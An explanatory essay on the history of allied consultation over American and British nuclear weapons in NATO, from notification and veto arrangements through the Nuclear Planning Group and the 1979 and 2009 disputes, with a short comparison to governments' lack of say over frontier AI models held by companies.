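# Consulting outside parties about dangerous capabilities they cannot access

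## What it means to be consulted about a capability someone else holds

Some states and companies hold capabilities that could do catastrophic harm to people who have no control over them. The holder is the state or company that physically controls the capability and can decide to use it. Governments that stand to suffer the harm often ask for a say in what the holder does. Nuclear allies have asked since the Second World War, and their dealings make up most of the record on how much say such a government can get. The same question has recently come up over the most advanced AI models, many of which American companies hold.

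West Germany in the 1960s is a clear example. By late 1964, the United States had stored nuclear weapons there with a combined yield that Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, put at more than 5,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In a war, American or allied forces would have fired some of these weapons from German soil and some at targets on it, but the decision to release them for use belonged to the US president. According to the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that publishes declassified government records, the West German government proposed in late 1967 that the United States should need its consent before any "selective", meaning limited, use of the weapons based in the country. In September 1968, President Lyndon Johnson and Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger instead agreed in an exchange of letters that the United States would consult West Germany about selective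 use, with a hot line set up for the purpose, but West Germany got no say over a general release, which meant all-out war.

### From notification to veto

West Germany asked for a right of consent and received a promise of consultation. Governments have often found it convenient to blur the difference between the two, and between these and weaker or stronger arrangements.

The weakest arrangement is notification, in which the holder tells another party about a decision it has already made. The first public assurance Britain received after the Second World War was not much stronger. In November 1950 President Harry Truman told reporters that the use of nuclear weapons in Korea had always been under "active consideration", and Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington. Truman promised him privately that he would not use the bomb without consulting Britain unless the United States was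 under attack. He refused to put this in writing, and the communiqué committed the United States only to keep the British government "informed".

The holder of a capability who consults another party hears its views before deciding but has no duty to follow them. For example, a 1971 agreement required the British prime minister to "consult directly with" the West German chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, but not to obtain the chancellor's consent. Jeffrey Michaels describes the agreement in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO would have decided on nuclear use.

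A joint decision goes further than consultation, because the holder has promised not to act unless the other party agrees. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 that neither the United States nor Britain would use the atomic bomb against third parties without the other's consent.

A veto is the power to stop an action, by legal right or physical means. Britain had a physical veto over the American Thor missiles it agreed to host in 1958. The missiles had a dual-key system, so each government had to take a physical step before anyone could fire them.

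An agreement to decide jointly is only a promise, and the holder of the capability can qualify it. In January 1952 the United States agreed that the use of its bomber bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", but "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", which the National Security Archive calls an escape clause. A dual key can't be qualified in this way. In 1983, when American cruise missiles were on their way to Britain, British officials discussed asking for a dual key, which would have moved the country from "joint decision" to "joint control". They dropped the idea because the request would have implied that Britain no longer trusted the Americans.

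### What NATO members owe one another

The *Report of the Committee of Three* (December 1956), by a group better known as the Three Wise Men, gives NATO's fullest definition of consultation. In May of that year the North Atlantic Council, the main political decision-making body, on which every NATO member sits, had asked the group for ways to improve cooperation outside the military field. By the time the committee finished, relations among the allies had gone through what it called severe strains.

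NATO's Committee of Three wrote that consultation means members discuss a problem together while policy is still taking shape, "before national positions become fixed". It takes more than exchanging information, telling the Council about national decisions already taken, or trying to win support for them. Ideally the discussion leads to a collective decision, and at minimum it ensures that no member acts without knowing what the others think.

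A government could meet that minimum by listening carefully and then doing exactly what it had intended. The committee tried to discourage this. It recommended that members not adopt firm policies on matters that significantly affect the alliance without adequate advance consultation, unless circumstances made such consultation "obviously and demonstrably impossible". It also recommended that members take the others' views into account even where the Council reached no consensus, and that a government departing from a consensus explain itself to the Council. But the committee accepted that final responsibility rests with national governments, that an extreme emergency might force one of them to act before it could consult, and that it would be unwise to list in advance every situation that calls for consultation. The report covers foreign policy in general and contains no procedure for nuclear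 release.

Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, signed in 1949, requires much less of its members. They "will consult together" whenever any one of them judges that a member's security, independence or territory is under threat. A member's own plan to do something dangerous is not itself a trigger, and the article doesn't specify how early the talks must happen or how much weight anyone must give them. Article 5, the collective defense clause, leaves each member to respond to an armed attack with "such action as it deems necessary", individually and in concert with the others.

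Michaels concludes that nothing in Article 5 restricts the type of weapon a member may use or obliges it to consult before using one. Consultation on nuclear use was voluntary. Members consulted because they needed one another's forces, and sometimes they did not consult at all, most notably in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The commitments that allies did obtain came from separate political agreements, such as the Athens Guidelines of 1962, which included the proviso "if time permits".

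### Consulted about what, and to what end

A holder can consult outside parties about its general policy, where it deploys its weapons, its plans for using them, or a particular decision to use them. Having a say in one of these does not give an outside party a say in the others. Under its security treaty with Japan, the United States would have had to ask the Japanese government before bringing nuclear weapons onto Japanese territory in a wartime emergency, but it otherwise kept broad freedom to use such weapons in a crisis. Churchill received a briefing on American bombing plans in January 1952 but still had to ask for an assurance that the United States would consult him if war came.

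In July 1965, Canadian officials learned that the US Air Force had moved nuclear weapons to Goose Bay, in Canada, after telling them that it had no immediate plans to do so. The two governments had not yet negotiated any authorization for using the weapons there. In September they approved one that required the president and the prime minister to consult before declaring the highest state of alert, but allowed the commander of their joint air defenses to use the weapons without that step in "emergency circumstances".

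Allies care most about the decision to use a capability in a particular case, which is also the decision that holders guard most closely. In January 1969, Harlan Cleveland, the US ambassador to NATO, told allies who wanted firmer procedures that "consultation is Presidential business".

Allies have also wanted opposite things from consultation. In a May 1958 memorandum, the State Department official Richard Breithut described two British worries, that the United States might fail to come to Britain's defense in time and that it might drag Britain into a war the United States had started. An ally that fears being dragged into a war wants a veto. A veto is useless to an ally that fears being left undefended, and other allies' vetoes endanger it because they give an attacker reason to doubt that anyone will respond. That doubt weakens extended deterrence, a nuclear state's promise to protect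 an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Michaels notes that, in the language of the time, fifteen fingers on the nuclear trigger also meant fifteen on the safety catch, so each ally that shared control could also block the weapons' use.

The first worry calls for some way to make the holder act, and hardly anyone has found a believable one. The strategist Klaus Knorr tried in 1963, suggesting that five members decide by majority vote whether to use a proposed NATO missile force in wartime. The United States and Britain, the two nuclear powers among the five, could both have voted against firing and lost. Michaels calls the scheme scarcely credible.

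West German officials wanted a say in any selective use of nuclear weapons on their soil, but they also feared that slow deliberation would let the fighting destroy the interior of the country, and they saw advantages in leaving the decision to Washington. Some allies were unsure they wanted a say at all. In the mid-1950s, some in the Danish government worried that the public would press the government to oppose any use if it knew Denmark could influence a nuclear decision.

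### Why holders do not simply share custody

Shared custody, meaning shared physical possession and control of the weapons, would answer many of these complaints, but American law ruled it out early. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the Quebec arrangement by preventing the United States from sharing responsibility for decisions on nuclear use. Canada's under-secretary for external affairs, A. D. P. Heeney, advised his prime minister in January 1951 that the act ruled out even a commitment to consult. In American practice, the authority to use the weapons comes from the president alone. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that a president may discuss the decision with others or delegate authority to subordinates without anyone else becoming a source of that authority.

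The Non-Proliferation Treaty added a second barrier when it came into force in 1970. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever" nuclear weapons or control over them, "directly, or indirectly". Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive such weapons or control over them. Whether NATO's nuclear arrangements comply with these articles has been disputed for decades. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. It retains custody in peacetime, but allied crews train to deliver the bombs and could do so in a war.

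Many parties to the treaty object that stationing the bombs abroad is already a "transfer", and that allies who help to decide nuclear policy exercise "control". NATO governments answer that a transfer happens only when control passes with the weapon, and that the treaty does not cover training or joint decision-making. The United States has argued that the treaty would no longer apply when the bombs were handed over in wartime. NATO also argued, in a February 2022 factsheet, that the arrangements existed before the negotiations began, that the Soviet Union knew of them, and that the two superpowers worded the text so as not to prohibit them.

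The legal scholar Anna Hood (2026), in *THE NUCLEAR NON-PROLIFERATION TREATY'S GORDIAN KNOT*, tested these positions against the treaty's wording, its drafting history and later practice. Her only firm conclusion was that the treaty continues to apply in wartime, so a nuclear state may not hand weapons, or control over them, to an ally's forces during a conflict. That is uncomfortable for NATO, which trains allied crews to deliver the weapons in wartime. She found the text too ambiguous to settle whether stationing, training and joint decision-making are allowed, and she suggests that opponents would do better to rely on the disarmament obligation in Article VI.

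Her analysis of "control" also applies to consultation. One dictionary definition of the word is to exercise a "restraining or directing influence". By that definition, an ally whose advice regularly held the United States back might be exercising forbidden control. Consultation is lawful if control means full power to decide, partly because the United States still makes the decision. The legal case for NATO's arrangements is therefore easiest to make when the allies have little influence.

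In 2023, President Vladimir Putin justified Russia's arrangement with Belarus by comparing it to NATO's, saying Russia was only doing what the Americans had done for decades. The Belarusian president announced that December that the deliveries were complete. It is unclear whether any warheads are there, and the headline of Reform.news' *NATO Sees No Nuclear Weapons in Belarus*, from June 2026, gives the alliance's view.

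### NATO's nuclear bodies in 2026

NATO allies discuss nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), which they created in December 1966. Every ally except France belongs to it, including those without nuclear weapons. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, defense ministers usually attend, the Secretary General chairs, and the group decides by consensus; the North Atlantic Council leaves nuclear questions to it. A Staff Group drawn from the national delegations does the detailed work. The High Level Group, made up of policy directors from the capitals and chaired by the United States, advises on policy, planning and where to place forces. NATO (2026) announced that the High Level Group last met in Helsinki on 21 October 2026. In June, the ministers had issued a short statement on modernizing NATO's nuclear forces and strengthening its planning, their first since 2007 according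 to UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*. A senior NATO official told the journal that the ministers' talks had not included transferring American weapons to allies.

It is less clear how much say the NPG has in a decision to fire. According to the 2022 factsheet, a NATO nuclear mission requires the group's explicit political approval as well as authorization from the US president and the British prime minister. Because the group works by consensus, any one member could on paper block a mission. NATO's policy page of May 2026 does not include this rule. It describes the NPG as a forum for consultation and decision-making "in peacetime, crisis and conflict", and the American weapons in Europe as under the "absolute control and custody" of the United States. Michaels writes that during the Cold War the group's remit covered peacetime policy but not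 wartime decisions.

### How an AI model differs from a warhead

A frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the limit of current capability, puts outside governments in a similar position, because someone else holds something that might do them great harm and they cannot inspect or stop it on their own. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works compare the two technologies because both promise large benefits, could harm whole societies, and have set off intense competition between states. Critics of the comparison reply that AI is a general-purpose technology, digital and hard to detect, and that private actors do much of the development. Three differences matter most to a party that wants a say. First, a model is a set of files, so its holder can share a copy and keep the original, and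 a thief can copy it without removing anything. This makes custody easier to share than with a warhead and much harder to take back. Second, the holder is often a company, so a foreign government may have to deal with both the company and the state whose laws bind it. Third, people use these models every day. No government has decided to use nuclear weapons in war since 1945, whereas developers release models to users many times a year. These releases turn foreign governments into customers who can lose the service, as some did for a time in the access disputes of 2026.

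## The case that early consultation shapes policy

In 1956 NATO's Committee of Three asked members to consult one another before their positions became fixed. People who think consultation gives allies real influence base most of their case on that timing. Once a president is deciding whether to fire, an ally can do little more than plead. Years earlier, while officials are still arguing about what the weapons are for, which ones to build and where to put them, an ally that understands the subject can change the outcome.

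NATO makes the strongest version of the claim when it says that, through the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), the allies keep political control of every aspect of its nuclear deterrence at all times. Historians usually claim less. Lutsch (2016), in *The Case for Nuclear Consultation with NATO*, argued that confidential, high-level talks in peacetime made American protection more credible and easier to accept for allies without nuclear weapons of their own. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen, in *Cooperation Among Democracies* (1995), attributed European influence on US foreign policy more broadly to democratic governments' habit of consulting one another.

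### A nuclear education

For most of the 1950s, allies knew too little about American nuclear weapons to argue about them. *A nuclear education* (Sayle 2020), a history of the NPG's origins, found that US officials released only limited information about the weapons in NATO's own war plans. In June 1960 even a senior West German general, Adolf Heusinger, wrongly stated that SACEUR, NATO's senior commander in Europe and always an American officer, needed the unanimous approval of the North Atlantic Council to authorize the use of nuclear warheads. State Department officials had known the year before that no such requirement existed, and were surprised that strategic planners in the Pentagon did not.

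American officials gradually concluded that some of the alliance's main quarrels came from this ignorance, and McNamara decided that teaching the allies would serve US interests best. He chaired a Special Committee of Defence Ministers whose call for permanent consultation led to the NPG. Consultation replaced the Multilateral Force, an abandoned plan for a jointly owned nuclear fleet. A committee open to all members met once a year to approve proposals, and the NPG did the detailed work. To keep its meetings manageable, only seven countries sat on the NPG at a time. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other allies took turns in the remaining three. The NPG's ministers first met in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967, and the rotation lasted until 1979.

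Some allies changed their minds as they learned more about the weapons. Secretary of State William Rogers (1969) gave the example of atomic demolition munitions in *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue*, a secret memorandum to President Richard Nixon. These were small nuclear charges meant to block an invader's path, particularly through mountains. West German officials "noticeably cooled" on them after examining how much of Germany the charges would destroy. Rogers added that none of the NPG's studies had shown how NATO could use more than a small fraction of the weapons in Europe without destroying most of the continent.

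Allied officials who have worked through studies like these can draft policy papers themselves, which gives the holder specific text to accept or amend. Once ministers adopt the text, military planners have to work from it. The holder can still depart from the policy, but it would have to go back on a text it agreed to, in front of governments whose troops and bases it needs.

Frühling and O'Neil (2017), in *Nuclear weapons, the United States and alliances in Europe and Asia*, show how such an agreement can constrain a holder. In 1962 the United States promised not to change its tactical nuclear forces in Europe unilaterally, a promise they describe as still a cornerstone of NATO's nuclear consensus. The United States owns the nuclear bombs in Turkey but could not easily remove them to show displeasure with the Turkish government without changing its relationship with all the other allies.

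McNamara also benefited from the NPG, which he used to win support for flexible response. Under this strategy, which NATO accepted in 1967, the alliance would try to meet an attack with conventional forces before using nuclear ones. The Europeans disputed American assessments that a purely conventional defense was feasible, and Frühling and O'Neil call the strategy that came out of these talks a genuine compromise.

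### The guidelines of 1969

Flexible response left open when and why NATO would first use a nuclear weapon. American officials stressed the danger of using any and wanted to keep any nuclear war small. Most Europeans wanted the Soviet Union to expect nuclear use early in a conflict, because they cared more about preventing a war than about how to fight one on their own territory. Rogers noted that the weapons Americans called "tactical" were "strategic" to the people living where they would explode.

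The European members of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group pressed for guidelines on nuclear use, while American officials urged careful study before anyone adopted a policy. At a meeting in Bonn on 11 October 1968, the ministers asked Britain and West Germany to draft guidelines for NATO's possible first use of tactical nuclear weapons. The two governments began work in November. By the end of January they disagreed only on whether the guidelines should cover giving commanders advance authority to fire, and whether they should limit the weapons' power, and so the fallout, depending on where NATO would use them. According to the historian Ilenia Santin, NATO's Secretary General, Manlio Brosio, also put forward his own ideas despite American dissent.

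According to Kamp (2025), in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO*, the allies agreed on the Provisional Political Guidelines in November 1969. A British minister told the House of Lords that defense ministers then met in Brussels on 3 December and adopted two documents, one on the defensive use of tactical weapons and one on consultation procedure (Hansard, *NATO Forces and Nuclear Weapons*).

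Denis Healey, the British defense secretary, told the NPG that year, in closed discussions quoted by Lutsch, that historians might one day wonder why front-line countries had left vital decisions to those furthest from the fighting. He thought these countries would go on doing so if this kind of work had let them think the problem through in peacetime and agree in principle on what an emergency might require.

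West Germany later won more specific commitments. By 1973 NATO had agreed not to use ground bursts, which produce the heaviest fallout, or weapons of more than ten kilotons (about two-thirds of the Hiroshima bomb's yield) on its own territory. Allies also gained influence over the choice of targets. The United States had preferred targets in Europe, including some in NATO countries, and wanted to avoid striking Soviet territory for as long as possible to avoid direct retaliation. The Europeans wanted strikes on the Soviet Union itself, so that the superpowers could not fight their war in Europe and come out largely unharmed. Kamp writes that the United States gradually made concessions and agreed to discuss potential targets with its partners at a regular conference. The General Political Guidelines of 1986 also covered what NATO would do if a first strike failed to stop the war. They mostly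 reflected the European preference for using a few weapons as a political signal over the American military's preference for using many to win battles.

Before the NPG existed, the United States and Britain chose the targets by themselves. There were strict military rules for requesting and authorizing nuclear weapons, but hardly any political framework for deciding what their use should achieve. Without the NPG, American planners would probably have kept filling that gap with their own assumptions.

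A sceptic could answer that the Americans handed over the drafting because they had little to fear from it, since the guidelines would not bind any president. The Americans asked the two governments to keep in touch during the work, and Rogers expected any disagreements to be largely matters of "degree and emphasis". Britain was itself a nuclear power and had generally backed the United States in refusing to give commanders advance authority. The West Germans moved toward the American position when they stopped favouring demolition charges.

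The 1973 limits are stronger evidence that consultation shaped policy, because they were specific, constrained military planners, and protected the country that had asked for them. Frühling and O'Neil note that West Germany sought less nuclear use on its soil than many proposed American policies envisaged. No war tested whether a commander who was losing would have kept to the ten-kiloton ceiling.

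Other critics worried that consultation would give the allies too much. In May 1969, the Labour MP Frank Allaun suggested to Healey that the West German government might be keen on the joint study because it hoped to loosen NATO's control over its future nuclear activity (Hansard, 1969). Healey replied, "Everything is possible," and then defended the NPG's work.

The allies' gains in written policy lasted only as long as governments kept using that policy. In 1999 NATO announced that it had ended its standing peacetime nuclear plans, and Kamp finds that the alliance has since largely forgotten the concepts its members spent two decades negotiating. When he wrote in November 2025, NATO had no agreed nuclear strategy.

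### The missiles of 1979

By 1977 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with several warheads that could reach targets across Western Europe. The United States was negotiating with Moscow over the superpowers' long-range weapons, but those talks did not cover the SS-20. According to Time's *NATO*, British officials claimed to have been the first to raise the growing imbalance, in a note to Washington early that year. In October the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned publicly in a London speech that limits on the superpowers' arsenals alone would weaken Western Europe's security unless the disparities in Europe were also addressed. He did not ask for new missiles. Frühling and O'Neil read the speech as a response more to American diplomacy than to the SS-20, since Schmidt feared that the United States would settle with the Soviet Union without consulting its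 allies.

That same month the NPG turned an existing task force into the High Level Group and asked it to study whether NATO needed new long-range nuclear forces in Europe. David McGiffert, a US assistant secretary of defense, chaired it. According to the National Security Archive, President Jimmy Carter's administration was not yet convinced that it needed to answer the SS-20 with new missiles.

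A year later the group was comparing mixes of weapons, including Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles launched from the ground or from submarines. In April 1979 it recommended an "evolutionary upward adjustment" in long-range forces, and the NPG endorsed its report as a basis for further work. According to the Department of Defense's *US Proposal for NATO Long-Range TNF Modernization* (1979), the United States then settled on a single program, drawn from the options the group had discussed, and brought it back to the allies in September. The group's final report recommended 572 missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, one reason was that missiles able to reach Soviet territory from Western Europe would deny the Soviet Union a "sanctuary" from which to attack.

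Ministers approved the plan on 12 December 1979. NATO would deploy American missiles, 108 Pershing IIs and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, while the United States offered to negotiate limits on such weapons with the Soviet Union. The United States would withdraw 1,000 older warheads from Europe, and the 572 new warheads had to fit within the reduced total. According to NATO's communiqué, every country in the integrated defense structure would take part in the program, though only some would host missiles.

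Schmidt got much of what he wanted from the decision. He had insisted that West Germany must not be the only country to take the missiles. Kieninger (2020), in *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation*, explains that Schmidt did not want his country to look like a half-nuclear power when its neighbors already envied its economic success and remembered the war. West Germany also turned down a proposal to have its own forces operate the cruise missiles. Both refusals surprised the Americans, and the matter was settled only when Belgium, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands agreed to host cruise missiles too. Schmidt had also wanted arms control talks to run alongside the deployment, and they did. The outcome he liked best, no Soviet or American missiles of this kind, became President Ronald Reagan's negotiating position in November 1981.

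The talks collapsed at the end of 1983, and the United States deployed its missiles despite huge protests across Western Europe (Michel, 2017, *NATO as a "Nuclear Alliance"*). The treaty eliminating both sides' missiles did not follow until 1987.

Lutsch cites the episode as a case of Britain and West Germany pushing a reluctant United States into a deployment. If he is right, it also shows that allies do not always use their influence to restrain the holder. Here they used it to get more capable weapons, including ones that could strike the Soviet Union from Europe.

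American politics could also have led to the missiles. The National Security Archive lists Schmidt's speech among the pressures on the administration, along with a campaign by former officials in the Committee on the Present Danger and the controversy over the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill with radiation, whose production Carter abruptly halted in 1978. His decision shook the alliance and gave the administration its own reasons to show that it could lead. An American official chaired the High Level Group, and the US government chose the final program. On this reading, Schmidt raised a political concern, and Washington responded with missiles that it might eventually have wanted anyway.

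If the allies had never met to discuss any of this, a later administration might still have offered missiles to West Germany alone, which would have refused them, or might have left the SS-20 out of its talks with Moscow. The case that the allies influenced the terms of the deployment is therefore stronger than the case that they influenced whether it happened. Spreading the missiles across several host states and linking the deployment to negotiations both met German demands. Those demands carried weight partly because the missiles had to be based somewhere, and an ally without suitable territory would not have had that source of influence.

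### The bombs that stayed in Germany

The German coalition government that took office in October 2009 promised to press for the removal of the last American nuclear weapons from Germany. The timing seemed good, because President Barack Obama had committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons in a speech in Prague that spring, and several other NATO members were also questioning the need to keep American bombs in Europe.

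Germany took the question to the alliance, where allies further east objected. They had no bombs on their soil because NATO had declared in 1997 that it had no intention of placing nuclear weapons in new member countries. Frühling and O'Neil found that these governments supported the bombs mainly to keep the United States committed to Europe and the allies united around the promise of collective defense, and less for the weapons' military value.

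NATO settled the dispute in its Deterrence and Defence Posture Review, which leaders approved at their Chicago summit in 2012. It kept nuclear weapons as "a core component" of the alliance's capabilities. The allies said they would consider reducing the shorter-range weapons assigned to NATO, but only if Russia took reciprocal steps that reflected its larger stockpile. A US official had put that stockpile at 2,000 to 4,000 weapons the year before. Germany still had 10 to 20 American bombs that September, according to *Germany and its American Nukes* (Hecht, 2012).

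The consulted party that made the most specific request did not get it, even though it was a host state and had held a permanent seat on the NPG from the beginning. The Obama administration had committed to extending the life of the bombs, so the review can look like an elaborate way of approving what the United States already planned. Lutsch thinks highly of the consultations and credits them with producing a consensus on keeping the weapons, but he says plainly that they did not provide a way to remove them.

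The reply is that other consulted parties did get what they wanted. Without a NATO process, Germany and the United States could have dealt with the matter between themselves, and a president who had called for disarmament might have been open to a quiet withdrawal. The United States had removed its nuclear weapons from Britain as recently as 2008. Consulting the whole alliance gave Poland and the Baltic states a say, and because NATO works by consensus, the existing arrangement stood unless everyone agreed to change it. This is good evidence that some allies influenced others, but weaker evidence that they influenced the United States, which did not have to give anything up.

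Consultation may have restrained Germany more than it restrained the holder of the weapons. When leading Social Democrats again called for the bombs' removal in 2020, Kieninger argued that Germany would lose its influence over nuclear matters in NATO if it left the nuclear arrangements. On this argument, Germany should keep the bombs to preserve its influence over them, even though it had failed to use that influence to get them removed.

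### Why influence is hard to prove

American officials often knew before a meeting what the allies would object to. If they changed a proposal in advance to avoid a quarrel, the minutes would show an ally agreeing to an American plan, and a historian could mistake the ally's influence for obedience. A historian could just as easily make the opposite mistake when an ally asks for something the holder already wants, receives it, and takes the credit.

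NATO's habits make both mistakes harder to correct. Governments worked hard to appear united in public even when they disagreed in private, and Santin notes that few official NPG records exist. For forty years defense ministers at least issued a communiqué after each NPG meeting. Alberque writes in *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués* that these covered key decisions, including the use of demolition munitions, and that the practice lapsed after 15 June 2007.

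The best evidence comes from cases where the holder's preference was on record beforehand and the result went the other way. One is the 1989 dispute over NATO's plan to replace the Lance, a missile with a range of less than 500 kilometers, with a newer weapon. West German officials saw that such missiles would mostly be based in, and aimed at, East and West Germany. As the politician Volker Rühe put it, "The shorter the missile, the deader the German." West Germany rejected the replacement, which alarmed the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and the US national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, who called its stand "unprecedented". In May 1989 the allies put off the decision, and within a year or so they had no need for the new missile. Even this case, however, does not isolate the effect of consultation. The Soviet Union's position in Europe was collapsing, President George H.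 W. Bush had proposed deep cuts in conventional forces as a way around the problem, and West Germany could have refused to host the weapon whether or not anyone consulted it.

South Korea, a similar ally that the holder did not consult, provides another test. It was also on a front line of the Cold War and relied on American nuclear weapons for its survival, but it had no equivalent of the NPG. Frühling and O'Neil found that South Korea had no influence over the nuclear forces protecting it. In 1970 the Nixon administration unilaterally announced that it would withdraw 20,000 troops from the country, and the United States did not disclose until 1975 that it kept nuclear weapons there.

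Frühling and O'Neil attribute the contrast with West Germany mainly to bargaining power. West Germany had a large economy and army, and the United States needed its agreement to make NATO's strategy work, whereas South Korea had little that the United States depended on. The United States may have created the NPG because its European allies already had leverage. Frühling and O'Neil still think the forum mattered, because it let those allies turn their leverage into detailed agreements on strategy.

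## The case that the decision must stay with the holder

None of the agreements allies won through the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) gave them a share in the decision to fire. American officials defended this throughout the Cold War, and French presidents defend a stricter version today. They argue that nuclear weapons protect an ally only while an enemy believes somebody will use them. If a response takes longer or needs more governments to agree, the enemy has more reason to doubt that it will come, and the allies are less safe than they were without a say.

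### Instant retaliation

In January 1954 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would rely mainly on its capacity "to retaliate instantly by means and at places of our own choosing". As Jeffrey Michaels recounts in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, this worried Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson. "Our" could mean the United States alone or the United States and its allies, and "instantly" seemed to leave no time to ask anyone. Pearson proposed the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". But he wanted a collective decision that would not hold up "speedy action in an emergency", so he accepted part of Dulles's case.

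Dulles told the North Atlantic Council that April that the United States would consult, but that the methods of consultation must not "themselves stand in the way of our security". Because some emergencies would leave no time to consult, he wanted the allies to agree in advance, as far as they could, on what to do in different circumstances. He also told them to treat nuclear weapons as having become "conventional". On that view, a government that authorized the defense of NATO had also authorized nuclear use, so no separate consultation was needed. Senior officers wrote this into a draft of MC 48, NATO's new strategic guidance, by making the authority to use nuclear weapons part of a general alert. The final version left out every reference to that authority.

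American defense officials wrote in 1958 that it was "imperative not to weaken the deterrent by making it appear" that the Council or any single ally had a veto. They cared about what Soviet leaders would believe. Even a veto that no ally would ever use could weaken the deterrent if Soviet leaders expected one of the fifteen governments to use it out of fear.

President Dwight Eisenhower said that if the British fought alongside the United States in a war that broke out in the normal way, the Americans could not wholly disregard their views on the use of nuclear weapons and British bases. An attack like Pearl Harbor would be different, because the United States would have to act at once.

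### The Athens Guidelines

In May 1961 the United States invited its allies to suggest how NATO might control the nuclear weapons assigned to it. A year later in Athens, ministers approved guidelines that linked consultation to the kind of attack NATO faced.

If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, the NATO allies accepted that chances to consult would be "extremely limited". If it launched a large conventional attack, consultation was "anticipated", which is closer to a forecast than a duty. The firmest wording applied to a more ambiguous attack that still threatened the forces and territory in its path and that NATO's conventional forces could not hold. In that case, a decision to use nuclear weapons "would be subject to prior consultation" in the Council, but the allies still had no right to refuse it.

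The guidelines also included the caveat "time and circumstances permitting". A 1985 report to the US Senate's foreign relations committee concluded from these words that consultation was not mandatory, and added that the chain of command did not require it either. In practice the holder would judge whether time permitted, and an ally that disagreed could complain only afterwards. The caveat was weakest in the ambiguous case, because a slow crisis leaves time to talk and a president would have had little excuse for skipping the Council.

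In the same year the United States agreed to consult the Council about using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, again if time permitted. Britain and other allies had worried since the Korean War that using American nuclear weapons in Asia could lead the Soviet Union to attack Europe.

The guidelines contained no procedure. A Pentagon analysis of July 1962 described an "obscure" process in which SACEUR, NATO's American commander in Europe, received his authorization from "unspecified NATO authorities". General Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, believed the president would release the weapons to him and the Council would then decide whether to use them. Nobody had settled whether the Council would vote or whether a majority would be enough. Its members would also have had to ask their governments for instructions.

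### Why voting schemes failed

Several people tried to design a vote that the holder and the allies could both accept. In 1958 President Charles de Gaulle proposed a directorate of the United States, Britain and France, which found little support. In early 1962 NATO's Secretary General, Dirk Stikker, suggested either weighted voting or leaving the decision to a small group of states, but the United States accepted neither.

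Klaus Knorr's 1963 scheme shows the problem most clearly. All fifteen members would have set policy by consensus in peacetime, but in wartime five of them would have decided by majority. Those five would have been the United States, Britain and three countries with no nuclear weapons of their own, enough for a majority.

If the three voted to fire and the two nuclear powers voted against, the motion would pass. The American president would then have to take part in a nuclear war he had voted against, and Soviet retaliation might fall on American cities. If the two nuclear powers voted to fire and the other three refused, the force would stay on the ground, and the Soviet Union would know in advance that it needed to frighten only three governments to keep it there. Michaels notes that the scheme's main advantage, giving countries without weapons real power over countries that had them, was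 also its greatest drawback.

Weighting the votes would not have helped much. The United States could still have lost unless it had enough weight to win every time, in which case the other votes would have been only advice. Shortly after he retired, Norstad suggested that a government that lost the vote could withhold its nuclear forces, except those it had already committed to NATO. That would have made the vote easier for a nuclear power to accept, but only because the result would not have bound the rest of its arsenal. Planners who tried to design jointly owned nuclear forces in these years never resolved how to override an American veto.

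### Special weight

When NATO adopted flexible response in 1967, its planners began to think more about small, selective nuclear strikes, many of which would have landed on or near allied territory. That April, West Germany insisted that host countries have a "special influence" on decisions to use the weapons. A year later, the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the governments most directly affected.

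The formula gave special weight to any country on or from whose territory NATO would use the weapons, any country that provided the warheads, and any country that provided or manned the aircraft or missiles to deliver them. It did not specify how much weight this meant, and it gave no country a veto. Because the United States supplied most of the warheads, the holder got special weight as well as the host. An ally that hosted no weapons and was not a target, but expected fallout or Soviet retaliation, got no special weight.

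In 1960 Norway's government had already sought a firmer commitment, asking that allied nuclear weapons not strike targets on Norwegian territory or in Norwegian waters without its approval. Norstad replied that commanders would obtain approval "to the maximum practicable extent".

### The questionnaire that the United States would not answer

In the summer of 1968, at the request of Secretary General Manlio Brosio, NATO's staff sent member governments a questionnaire about how consultation on nuclear use would work. The staff asked who would make the final decision and who could start the consultation. They also asked whether the allies should aim for a "convergency of judgment" on the time, place, type and number of weapons, and whether the nuclear power would tell the allies its decision.

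The United States deliberately did not reply. When the ambassadors of the NPG countries met on 17 December, the other allies had largely agreed that they wanted procedures to let every government give its views on a proposed use. Governments would do this in the Council or in the Defence Planning Committee, which handled defense matters after France left NATO's military command in 1966. The Secretary General would pass those views to the nuclear powers. The allies left the final decision with those powers and did not ask for unanimity.

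They were asking to be heard, which seems compatible with nearly everything American officials had said since 1954. British and Canadian representatives went further and suggested that the Council or the committee should be able to veto nuclear use after the president had released the weapons. American officials objected that NATO would be unable to act if communications failed or nobody could assemble the committee. They wrote in April 1969 that an enemy must not come to think he could slow or paralyze the decision by destroying "a single mechanism or channel of consultation."

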